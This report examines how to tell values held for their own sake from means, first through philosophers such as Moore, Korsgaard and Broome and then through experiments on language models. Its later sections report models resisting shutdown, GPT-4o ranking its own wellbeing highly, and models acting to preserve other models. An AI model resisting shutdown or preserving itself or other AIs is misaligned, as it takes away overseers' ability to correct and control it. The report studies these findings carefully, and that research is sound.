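In Moore's test, we judge a thing by imagining that it alone exists, which changes its setting as drastically as possible. Moore says in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that this keeps us from mistakenly thinking that whatever we can't do without must be good in itself. For example, he allows that perhaps nothing very good can exist in our world without freedom, but he thinks freedom has no value of its own.

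Moore also warns that one part of a whole can be worthless by itself without the rest holding all the value. Someone who enjoys a symphony feels pleasure and is aware of the music. The awareness might be worth nothing without the pleasure, but the same pleasure without any music might be worth much less than the enjoyment.

This warning rests on a principle from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the book's first chapter, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and mere consciousness may also have little value, but consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. He called such wholes organic. He was writing about what is good, but a person's wants can have the same structure.

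A part of an organic whole is easy to confuse with a means, because both can be worthless alone yet necessary for something valuable. Moore tells them apart by asking what would remain without them. If the laws of nature changed so that agent B could be healthy without vegetables, she would still have exactly what she wanted. But if we take the music out of the enjoyment of a symphony, we no longer have the thing that was valuable.

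Suppose an art lover would rather have a dish of ice cream than a painting in a crate that nobody will ever open. The painting may be a means to his pleasure, or looking at it may be what he wants, with the painting as a part of that. An experimenter could test this by offering him a drug that gives the same pleasure without the painting. If he wants only the pleasure, he has no reason to refuse.

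### A meal enjoyed only in good health

Organic wholes can make the equal-consequence and dead-end tests disagree. Suppose the cook feeds agent F for a month at a time, and F is healthy throughout any month in which she gets enough nutrients. She loves vegetables when she is healthy, but they taste bitter to her when she isn't, so her reward for a month of vegetables is 4 in good health and −1 in bad health. Her reward for ice cream is always 2, and her reward for health is always 3.

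| | Vegetables | Ice cream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | vegetables |
| Equal-consequence test (ice cream comes with the pill) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | vegetables |
| Dead-end test (vegetables have no nutrients) | −1 | 2 | ice cream |

If the values of food and health simply added up, both tests would measure the same difference between the two foods. For agent F, vegetables are ahead by 2 in the equal-consequence test and behind by 3 in the dead-end test. The gap between these results is

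2 − (−3) = 5

which is how much good health adds to her reward for vegetables, over and above anything it adds to her reward for ice cream.

Neither test is wrong, because agent F prefers vegetables for themselves when she is healthy and ice cream for itself when she isn't. An observer who ran only the dead-end test might class her with agent B, who dislikes vegetables in any state of health. Conversely, someone who finds chicken soup comforting only when she is ill might choose it in the dead-end test and reject it in the equal-consequence test.

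Even if both tests lead to the same choice, the values may not be additive. If agent F's reward for vegetables in bad health were 3, she would choose them every time, but her reward would still depend on her health. To notice this, the observer would have to measure how strongly she prefers vegetables in each test.

A disagreement may also have an instrumental cause. Suppose a diner dislikes vegetables but belongs to a club that gives a prize to members who both eat vegetables and stay healthy. She may make the same three choices as agent F to win the prize. Before concluding that someone wants a combination for its own sake, an observer has to remove the combination's further effects, such as the prize.

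We can fit agent F into the usual formula by treating "vegetables in good health" and "vegetables in bad health" as different states, each with its own reward. But each yes-or-no condition that could affect how much she enjoys a meal doubles the number of versions to compare. Forced choices are practical only because most conditions make little difference to most wants.

### Ends that depend on a condition

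Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers have confused the question of whether a thing is good as an end or as a means with the question of whether its goodness depends on anything outside it. If we treat these as the same question, we will conclude that anything good only under some condition is merely a means.

Her counterexamples include mink coats, handsome china and beautifully enamelled frying pans. People want such things partly for their own sakes, but only because they are also useful. A man who loves his enamelled pan would choose it over a plain steel pan that cooks just as well, but if it had a hole in it, he would rather have a vase. The dead-end test makes the pan look like a mere means because it removes the usefulness on which his love of the pan depends. The equal-consequence test keeps the pan useful, so it is the better test for ends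 of this kind.

In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard (1986) finds a similar idea in Aristotle, who thought it childish to work all one's life for the sake of amusement but sensible to amuse oneself in order to work. On her reading, amusement can still be an end, worth choosing because of its place in a life that also contains serious activity.

Values that depend on context are a problem for Amin and Singh's procedure, in which the agent settles in a single state forever. A woman who loves an hour of chess after work may find the prospect of nothing but chess unbearable. If she rejects it, the experimenter learns that she doesn't want endless chess, but not whether she wants her evening game for its own sake.

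Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it, so he would probably credit agent F's extra 5 points to the combination of vegetables and health. A follower of Korsgaard could say instead that agent F values the vegetables themselves more when she is healthy. Both descriptions give the same totals and therefore predict the same choices, so forced choices cannot show which is correct.

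### Diana's dress

In agent F's case, the condition is a consequence of the meal, so cutting off the consequence spoils the test. Other conditions lie in the past, so cutting off consequences does not change them. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the example of a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana. They build on an argument by the philosophers Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because it is unique or rare.

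Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish to feel connected to Diana may help cause people to value the dress, but they deny that people therefore value it only as a means to that feeling. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it. The wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never go there.

We can present this to a collector as a forced choice. A museum has the dress and a perfect copy. It will seal one in a vault forever and burn the other, and the collector must choose which one to save. Nobody will see the saved dress again, and he will forget having made the choice. If he saves the original, he isn't doing so for any use or pleasure he expects from it later.

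This test keeps the dress's history, whereas Moore's removes it, since a dress alone in the universe never belonged to anybody. An experimenter who wants to know what someone values for its own sake should therefore remove a thing's consequences and try to leave everything else unchanged.

Some philosophers would say that the collector values a state of affairs, namely that a dress worn by Diana exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if we value the dress's existence, it is because we value the dress. They also doubt that anyone can identify the right state, which might be that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody wilfully destroys it.

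An experimenter has to pick one of these because he can offer only states. A poor choice may hide what a person cares about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom they quote, points out that a woman who loves a gravely ill man may want him to die quickly. An observer who knew only that she chose his death over his survival might conclude that she didn't care about him.

### Reasons instead of choices

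Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, distinguishes ends from means by a person's reasons. On his account, someone who values a thing for the sake of something else wants it to contribute to that other thing, and tends to treat this desire as a reason to acquire the thing, protect it or respond favourably to it in some other way. If she values it for its own sake, at least some of her reasons for such responses don't come from a desire of this kind.

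The desire isn't enough by itself. A window shopper may long to wear a dress she has no use for, but if she doesn't treat that longing as a reason to buy it, Tenen says she doesn't value the dress for the sake of wearing it. Judging that a thing would be useful isn't enough either. Tenen describes a student who thinks it would be best to study at the library but has no desire to go, and wouldn't go even if someone called off that night's party. In Tenen's view, the student doesn't value the library for the sake of studying, though he may wish he did.

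Tenen uses his account to criticise the popular test of asking whether a person would accept a replacement. Guy Fletcher had argued that heirlooms are valuable for their own sakes partly because people can reasonably refuse to exchange them. Tenen's counterexample is Candace, who loses a ring that belonged to her partner's grandmother. She cares about the ring only because it makes her partner happy, but she wouldn't accept another because no other ring would do that. The test can also fail in the other direction, since someone may enjoy a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it later instead.

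The equal-consequence test avoids the mistake about Candace if the experimenter can find a substitute that would make her partner equally happy, but such a substitute may not exist. If she accepts the substitute, the ring was a means.

Tenen also discusses a cyclist who admires a bike for the features that make it fast. Another cyclist might value the same bike only for winning races. To tell them apart, we could offer each a choice between the fast bike and a slower one with a head start, so that both bikes would win the same races. Only the cyclist who admires the fast bike's features would have a reason to prefer it.

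Tenen's account therefore often agrees with the tests, though it requires more than they can show. He thinks animals and very young children have at most an early, incomplete form of valuing one thing for the sake of another, because they don't reflect on their desires and adopt them as reasons. On his view, the rats that stopped pressing a lever for spoiled food had wanted the food but hadn't valued the lever in the full sense.

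### The mother's choice described again

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the philosopher who says that a mother is selfish thinks she wants to *believe* that her son is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Yudkowsky replies that she would then be indifferent between any two futures in which she had the same state of mind, such as one where her son was safe and one where she had been deceived into thinking so.

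When the philosopher hears about mothers who die for their sons, he appeals instead to the importance that such a mother attached to her decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error and explains why it is tempting. A mother has to imagine her son alive in order to save him, so her thought does help cause the rescue. But the thought represents her aim and needn't be the aim itself, just as a baker uses a recipe without putting it into the cake.

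A more careful philosopher could avoid the type error by redescribing the outcome "the son lives and the mother dies" as "the son lives and the mother dies having done something important". He could then claim that all the utility comes from her having done something important and none from her son's life. This is a claim about outcomes, and it is consistent with what she did.

The same move can be used against the cook's tests. Agent B chooses vegetables at an ordinary lunch and ice cream when it comes with the pill, and the cook infers that she wants to be healthy. Another observer might say that she doesn't care about her health, and just likes vegetables more than ice cream when there is no pill and less when there is one. If an observer may always divide outcomes in this way, no series of choices can count against any account of what a person wants.

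### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on such divisions in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, whose preferences seem to form a circle. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could go mountaineering.

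Maurice can defend himself by saying that staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences are no longer circular. But someone whose preferences really were circular could use the same defense. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to care about being a coward, Maurice is consistent. If it isn't, his two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, and his preferences are irrational.

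The rule excludes the rival account of agent B. If she doesn't care about her health, the pill gives her no reason to change her mind about vegetables. The cook may therefore treat the vegetables as the same in both lunches, and B's switch needs another explanation, such as her wish for health.

For the mother, the answer depends on what "importance" means. If it means only that she ranked saving her son above her other options, it isn't a further feature of the outcome that she could have a reason to want. If it means a feeling of having done something momentous, the philosopher may include it under the rule, since it may be rational to want such a feeling. But that feeling, like any other state, can be separated from the son's life. We could ask mothers to imagine choosing between flicking a switch that saves the child but feels trivial, and a heroic act that feels momentous but fails to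 save the child. A mother who would flick the switch cares more about her child than about the feeling.

Broome's rule requires the observer to decide which differences it is rational to care about, which is another of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. The rule can also mislead him, because he wants to know what a particular diner cares about, whether or not it is rational. If she irrationally hates blue plates and the cook happens to serve the nutrient-free vegetables on one, the observer will treat the colour as irrelevant and wrongly conclude that she wanted the nutrients. He can use the rule to dismiss far-fetched distinctions at the start, but if he suspects that a difference matters to this diner, he should change it and see whether her choice changes too.

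### When the menu matters

The economist Amartya Sen collected cases in which a person's choice between two things depends on what else is available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last one in the basket, but takes one when there are two. Another person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would leave if the acquaintance also offered cocaine.

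The guest and the visitor both seem to reverse their preferences when the menu grows, and neither is being foolish. Taking the last apple is rude, so under Broome's rule the guest has a reason to treat it as a different outcome from taking an apple when others remain. The visitor's case is different because the offer of cocaine lets him learn something about the host and about what tea with him might be like. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without considering what the person is trying to do.

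The cook's menus could mislead him in both ways. A diner who sees a health pill beside the ice cream may feel that choosing vegetables would now look fussy. If he offers her vegetables without nutrients, she may wonder what else is wrong with them. He can avoid this by keeping the menu the same and making the change beforehand. If he gives her the pill at breakfast, her lunch is still a choice between ordinary vegetables and ice cream, but the vegetables no longer affect her health.

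This doesn't help when the available options are part of what a person wants. Sen observed that fasting differs from starving because someone who fasts could have eaten. An experimenter therefore can't find out whether a woman values fasting by making her choose between two meals or by taking all the food away. He has to leave her free to eat or refuse.

### Whether preference is anything beyond choice

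If two descriptions of the mother's aim led to the same choices in every possible situation, there might still be a fact about which was true. That depends on what a preference is. Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, many economists have treated "she prefers tea to coffee" as shorthand for a pattern in her choices. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List call this view behaviourism and defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real mental states and choices are evidence of them.

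A behaviourist can keep much of the distinction between ends and means, because agents A and B would choose differently if vegetables lost their nutrients, and that is a fact about their choices even if nobody ever runs the test. But he must say there is nothing further to discover about two people who would choose alike in every situation, such as agent B and the perverse agent E.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. The cook's tests also depend on the diner's beliefs. An observer who leaves out beliefs can't explain why it matters whether the cook told the diner that the nutrients were gone.

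In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman treats a preference as a comparison that includes everything the person considers relevant. Such a preference ranks lunches by their total value, not by their terminal value alone.

Dietrich and List think that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. A thermometer reading may be a doctor's only evidence of a fever, but it isn't the fever itself. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that facts about the brain can't refute economic models, because the models aren't about the brain. Setting such facts aside may be sensible when predicting what people will buy, but it is less suitable for distinguishing terminal from instrumental values, because two people with different ends may buy the same things until their circumstances change.

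A mentalist can use evidence that a strict behaviourist has to leave out, such as the cyclist's own explanation of why he looks after his bike. Asking him is the natural way to find out about reasons of the kind that Tenen describes, but people's answers can be wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

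He can also watch what a person finds out before choosing. A diner who says she eats vegetables for the taste, but always asks about their vitamin content, gives him a reason to run the dead-end test. Feelings are another clue, though Tenen warns that no emotion neatly separates ends from means. People grieve for those they love and not for a mere tool, but they also don't grieve for a pleasure that has ended, even one they wanted for itself. And they get angry with a car that breaks down, even when they have another one to drive.

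## Tests on language models

Batson needed new participants for every condition of his experiments. With a language model, experimenters can repeat the same forced choice thousands of times, change the consequences of an option by rewriting a sentence, and record what happens inside the model while it answers. But they control only the text the model receives, and the model may not interpret it as they intended.

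### Choices between written outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and it had to answer "A" or "B".

From many such answers they estimated a utility for every description. Their method assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next, around an average μₓ and with a spread σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

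Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model picks x about 92% of the time.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that these utilities predicted 92% of the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made on pairs left out of the calculation. The same method predicted 50% of the choices of a program that answered at random, which suggests that GPT-4o's choices were fairly consistent with one another.

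However, the utilities combine terminal and instrumental value. GPT-4o's answers implied that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might value its wellbeing for its own sake or as a means to helping many users. The choices can't show which, because the descriptions leave out what each outcome would lead to.

Forcing a model to choose can hide indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when offered $10,000, and always took the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expressed indifference by answering "A". Using only one order would have made this look like a preference, so they used both and averaged the results.

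GPT-4o and a smaller version of it ranked options in much the same way when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, reworded them or put pages of programming material before them. But when asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, even the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility only a little more than 60% of the time. A model's stated choices can therefore stay consistent when questions are reworded, yet only imperfectly predict what it will do when it isn't given a list of options.

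### Twenty small decision trees

In one experiment on means and ends, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small decision trees, each with two starting states and two final states. Each starting state led to the better final state with some probability, such as 70% for one and 20% for the other. They then looked for rewards on the final states alone that would explain the model's utilities for all four states.

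Suppose a model's utilities are 1 for being promoted and −1 for being passed over. If working hard brings promotion 70% of the time and coasting brings it 20% of the time, their values as means are:

- for working hard, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4;
- for coasting, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

The instrumentality loss measures how far the model's utilities are from the best fit of this kind. It would be zero for a model with exactly these four utilities. If the utility of working hard were 0.7 instead, no set of rewards for the final states would fit perfectly, and the extra 0.3 might be value placed on hard work for its own sake.

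The loss fell substantially as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models value the starting states as means to the final ones. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the probabilities matching the model's own beliefs. A model that gave hard work an 85% chance of success would also give it a utility of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, without valuing work for its own sake. The pattern could also come from imitation, if the model had learned to copy people's ratings, including their ratings of means.

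Mazeika and colleagues repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities. For example, working hard made promotion *less* likely. The loss stayed high, even for the most capable models. They don't state in the preprint whether the prompts included the probabilities, and the meaning of the result depends on this.

If the prompts left out the swapped probabilities, each model gave its usual utilities and only the researchers' calculation changed. With the two probabilities swapped, the calculation predicts −0.6 for working hard and 0.4 for coasting, and a model with ordinary beliefs about offices will not match those values. The poor fit would be evidence that the models' utilities reflect how the world usually works. But this wouldn't be a dead-end test, because the researchers wouldn't have removed a consequence.

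If the prompts did include the probabilities, the models kept preferring hard work when it no longer brought any advantage. They might have valued work for its own sake, repeated a preference from training (as the long-trained rats kept pressing the lever), or not taken the strange odds seriously.

The first possibility seems more likely. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered gambles with stated odds, and the larger models' utilities for these gambles were close to the average utility of the prizes. Models that can use stated odds in a gamble should have made some use of them here too. A direct test would include the change in the options by having the model choose between working hard and coasting at a firm that has already decided whom to promote.

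### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues removed a consequence of picking up a key in their maze experiments. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs with the door removed, and in 67.3% of runs in the maze with two equally short routes.

Each figure comes from about 100 runs. For the maze with two routes, the researchers also ran a control with the same layout but no key. The model reached the goal in 75.5% of the control runs and 71.4% of the runs with a key, so the key lowered the success rate only slightly.

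The control could also have shown whether the key attracted the model at all, but Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same route when the key was absent. If it took that route two-thirds of the time anyway, perhaps because it tended to try one direction first, the key would not explain the 67.3%. They report that paths with and without the key overlapped by only about 66% on average, and they attribute the difference to the key. But the model's moves vary from run to run, so we would also need to know how much two runs without a key differ.

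If the key did attract the model, one explanation is that the model misunderstood the task. The instructions asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but they also explained how keys work, stressed that it needed the key before it could open a door, and gave an example maze with a key and a door. The model may have taken this as advice to get the key first. The researchers could check by adding a sentence saying that this maze has no door.

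Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully override this association. The model's behavior differs from a rat's habit of pressing one lever, because the model has to work out a series of moves to reach the key. Its behavior is closer to acting on an out-of-date total value, which the model learned for keys in other settings and still applies in this one.

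The model may also value keys terminally, but if so, only slightly, since it left the key alone in 83% of runs without a door. An association from training seems the best explanation, because it accounts for the attraction to keys in particular without assuming another terminal value. An experimenter could test this by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that opens doors in the same way. If the model ignored the object whenever there was no door, but still collected useless keys, its past associations with keys would be the likely cause.

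### Shutting a model down

The same question matters more when a model seems to want to survive. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models interfered with a shutdown. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models had received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, published that July, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why. They ran a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each of five conditions:

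| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown partway through the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to allow it | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown after the task, with no instruction about priority | 100% |

They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the 93% in the first row includes many runs in which the model tried to hand in its answers early or save its work rather than fight the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three conditions.

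The last row is close to a dead-end test. The model stopped resisting shutdown once it had submitted its answers, when staying on could no longer help it complete the task. This is good evidence that it had resisted mainly to complete the task.

It doesn't show that survival has no terminal value for the model, because the instruction to shut down was still there. Consider two hypothetical models:

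| | Model with no wish to survive | Model with a mild wish to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying on, for itself | 0 | 1 |
| Value of finishing the task | 4 | 4 |
| Value of obeying an ordinary shutdown instruction | 3 | 3 |
| Value of obeying one with clear priority | 6 | 6 |
| Shutdown partway through | resists, 4 to 3 | resists, 5 to 3 |
| Shutdown partway through, with clear priority | complies, 6 to 4 | complies, 6 to 5 |
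| Shutdown after the task | complies, 3 to 0 | complies, 3 to 1 |

Both make the same choices. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to remove the instruction as well as the task, for instance by telling the model that the user doesn't mind whether it shuts down or stays on with nothing to do, then letting it choose. None of the five conditions did this. Google DeepMind accepts that the results are compatible with a mild preference for survival, but considers this experiment too sensitive to wording to measure one.

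It is also unclear whether the model believed the notice was real. In 33% of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, it wrote in its reasoning that the notice might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning. This helps explain the resistance, but it also weakens the evidence from compliance. If the model thought the threat of replacement was part of a game, its compliance reveals little about how it would respond to a real threat.

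In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced but did not end the resistance of OpenAI's models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's wording in their set-up and also found it less effective than their own wording.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, published in 2026, reports a much larger set of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes resisted shutdown to complete a simple task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only need to know which instruction takes priority. But it isn't evidence of a wish to survive either, since we wouldn't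 expect such a wish to depend on where an instruction appears.

### Survival as a means

Readers of the DeepMind analysis disagreed about how reassuring it was. One commented that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model will have a reason to resist shutdown whenever someone gives it a task. On this view, clear instructions only outweigh that reason in one case, and nobody can write an instruction for every case. Someone replied that a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task differs from one that tries to preserve itself in any setting. The first kind is much easier to control if developers can set a model's goals and limits in each conversation.

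In this report's terms, both sides could agree that survival has a reward of zero and still disagree about its total value. The dental patient kept her appointments although she disliked the chair, and a model could likewise resist shutdown across thousands of different tasks without wanting to survive for its own sake. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* expects a gradual transition between instrumental and terminal values. The tests still matter for choosing a remedy, because letting a model finish its task would remove a reason to survive that came from the task, but not a terminal wish to survive.

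Another commenter cited experiments by the AI company Anthropic that seemed to show models resisting shutdown even without a specific goal. That would be stronger evidence of a terminal value, because no assigned task would explain the resistance. But such a model may still have general aims from training, such as being helpful, and may expect that it can serve them only if it keeps running.

Models sometimes also act to preserve *other* models, according to University of California research reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggested several explanations: patterns learned from human behaviour, a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AIs. A model's wish for its own survival can't fully explain this behaviour unless the model expects something in return. An experimenter could borrow Batson's method and let the model withdraw while someone else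 decides the other model's fate. A model that only wanted to avoid causing harm itself should withdraw, but one that wanted the other model to survive should not.

### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can list an agent's possible goals, and they also ask how finely to describe each one. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether it would go for cheese that it could eat only later. Adding another condition can make any description of its goal more precise. They conclude that goal-directedness, as measured, is not an objective fact about a system but a measure of how well the system fits the observer's way of modelling it.

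Gemini's resistance in the shutdown experiment fits a wish to finish the maths, to avoid losing work already done, or to solve whatever puzzle the experimenter had set. An observer who had considered only survival and obedience would have described the result differently from one who had considered all these goals.

Still, forced choices can separate many of these descriptions. If the mouse wants any cheese, it will accept a different piece. If Gemini wants only to avoid losing work, it should comply as soon as the machine has saved its answers, even with problems left to solve. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection applies more strongly to an unqualified claim that a model "has a survival drive" than to the claim that a model stops resisting once its task is complete, because the second claim describes what the model does under two stated conditions. They accept that such measures can be useful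 if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

### Looking inside the model

An observer who can't tell from choices which values are terminal may look for the goal inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal settings. The program did no better than chance. They argue that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so a goal need not be recognisable from a network's internal settings.

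Other researchers have had more success reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They use a probe, a small program trained to extract one kind of information from those numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to estimate an outcome's utility from the activations the model produced when processing a description of it. For small models the probes were hardly better than chance, but for the largest their estimates predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities calculated from the choices themselves.

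This is evidence that the larger models represent how attractive an outcome is. But the probes learned from the same forced choices, so they measure total value. A probe for the value of hard work would give a high reading whether the model valued work for itself or as a means to promotion. An experimenter could learn more by comparing the readings before and after telling the model that promotion was impossible.

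Probes can be more useful for finding out what a model believes. Arghal and colleagues used them to reconstruct how GPT-OSS-20B represented mazes without keys. The reconstructions placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were often wrong about walls. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about the maze.

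The reconstructions are unreliable, though. Between 61% and 87% of the moves that were mistakes in the reconstructed maze were correct in the real one, depending on the maze's size. The model must often have been using information that the probe missed.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze with the goal or starting point in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer, one stage of the model's processing, never changed its next move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all the layers always changed the move, but that alters too much at once to show which information mattered.

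To test why the model goes for the key, an experimenter could change only its representation of whether there is a door. If the model then ignored the key, it had been fetching the key to open a door it wrongly represented as being there. If it still went for the key, the experimenter could rule out that mistake, but would need another test to tell whether the key was an end for the model or the model went for it because of an association.
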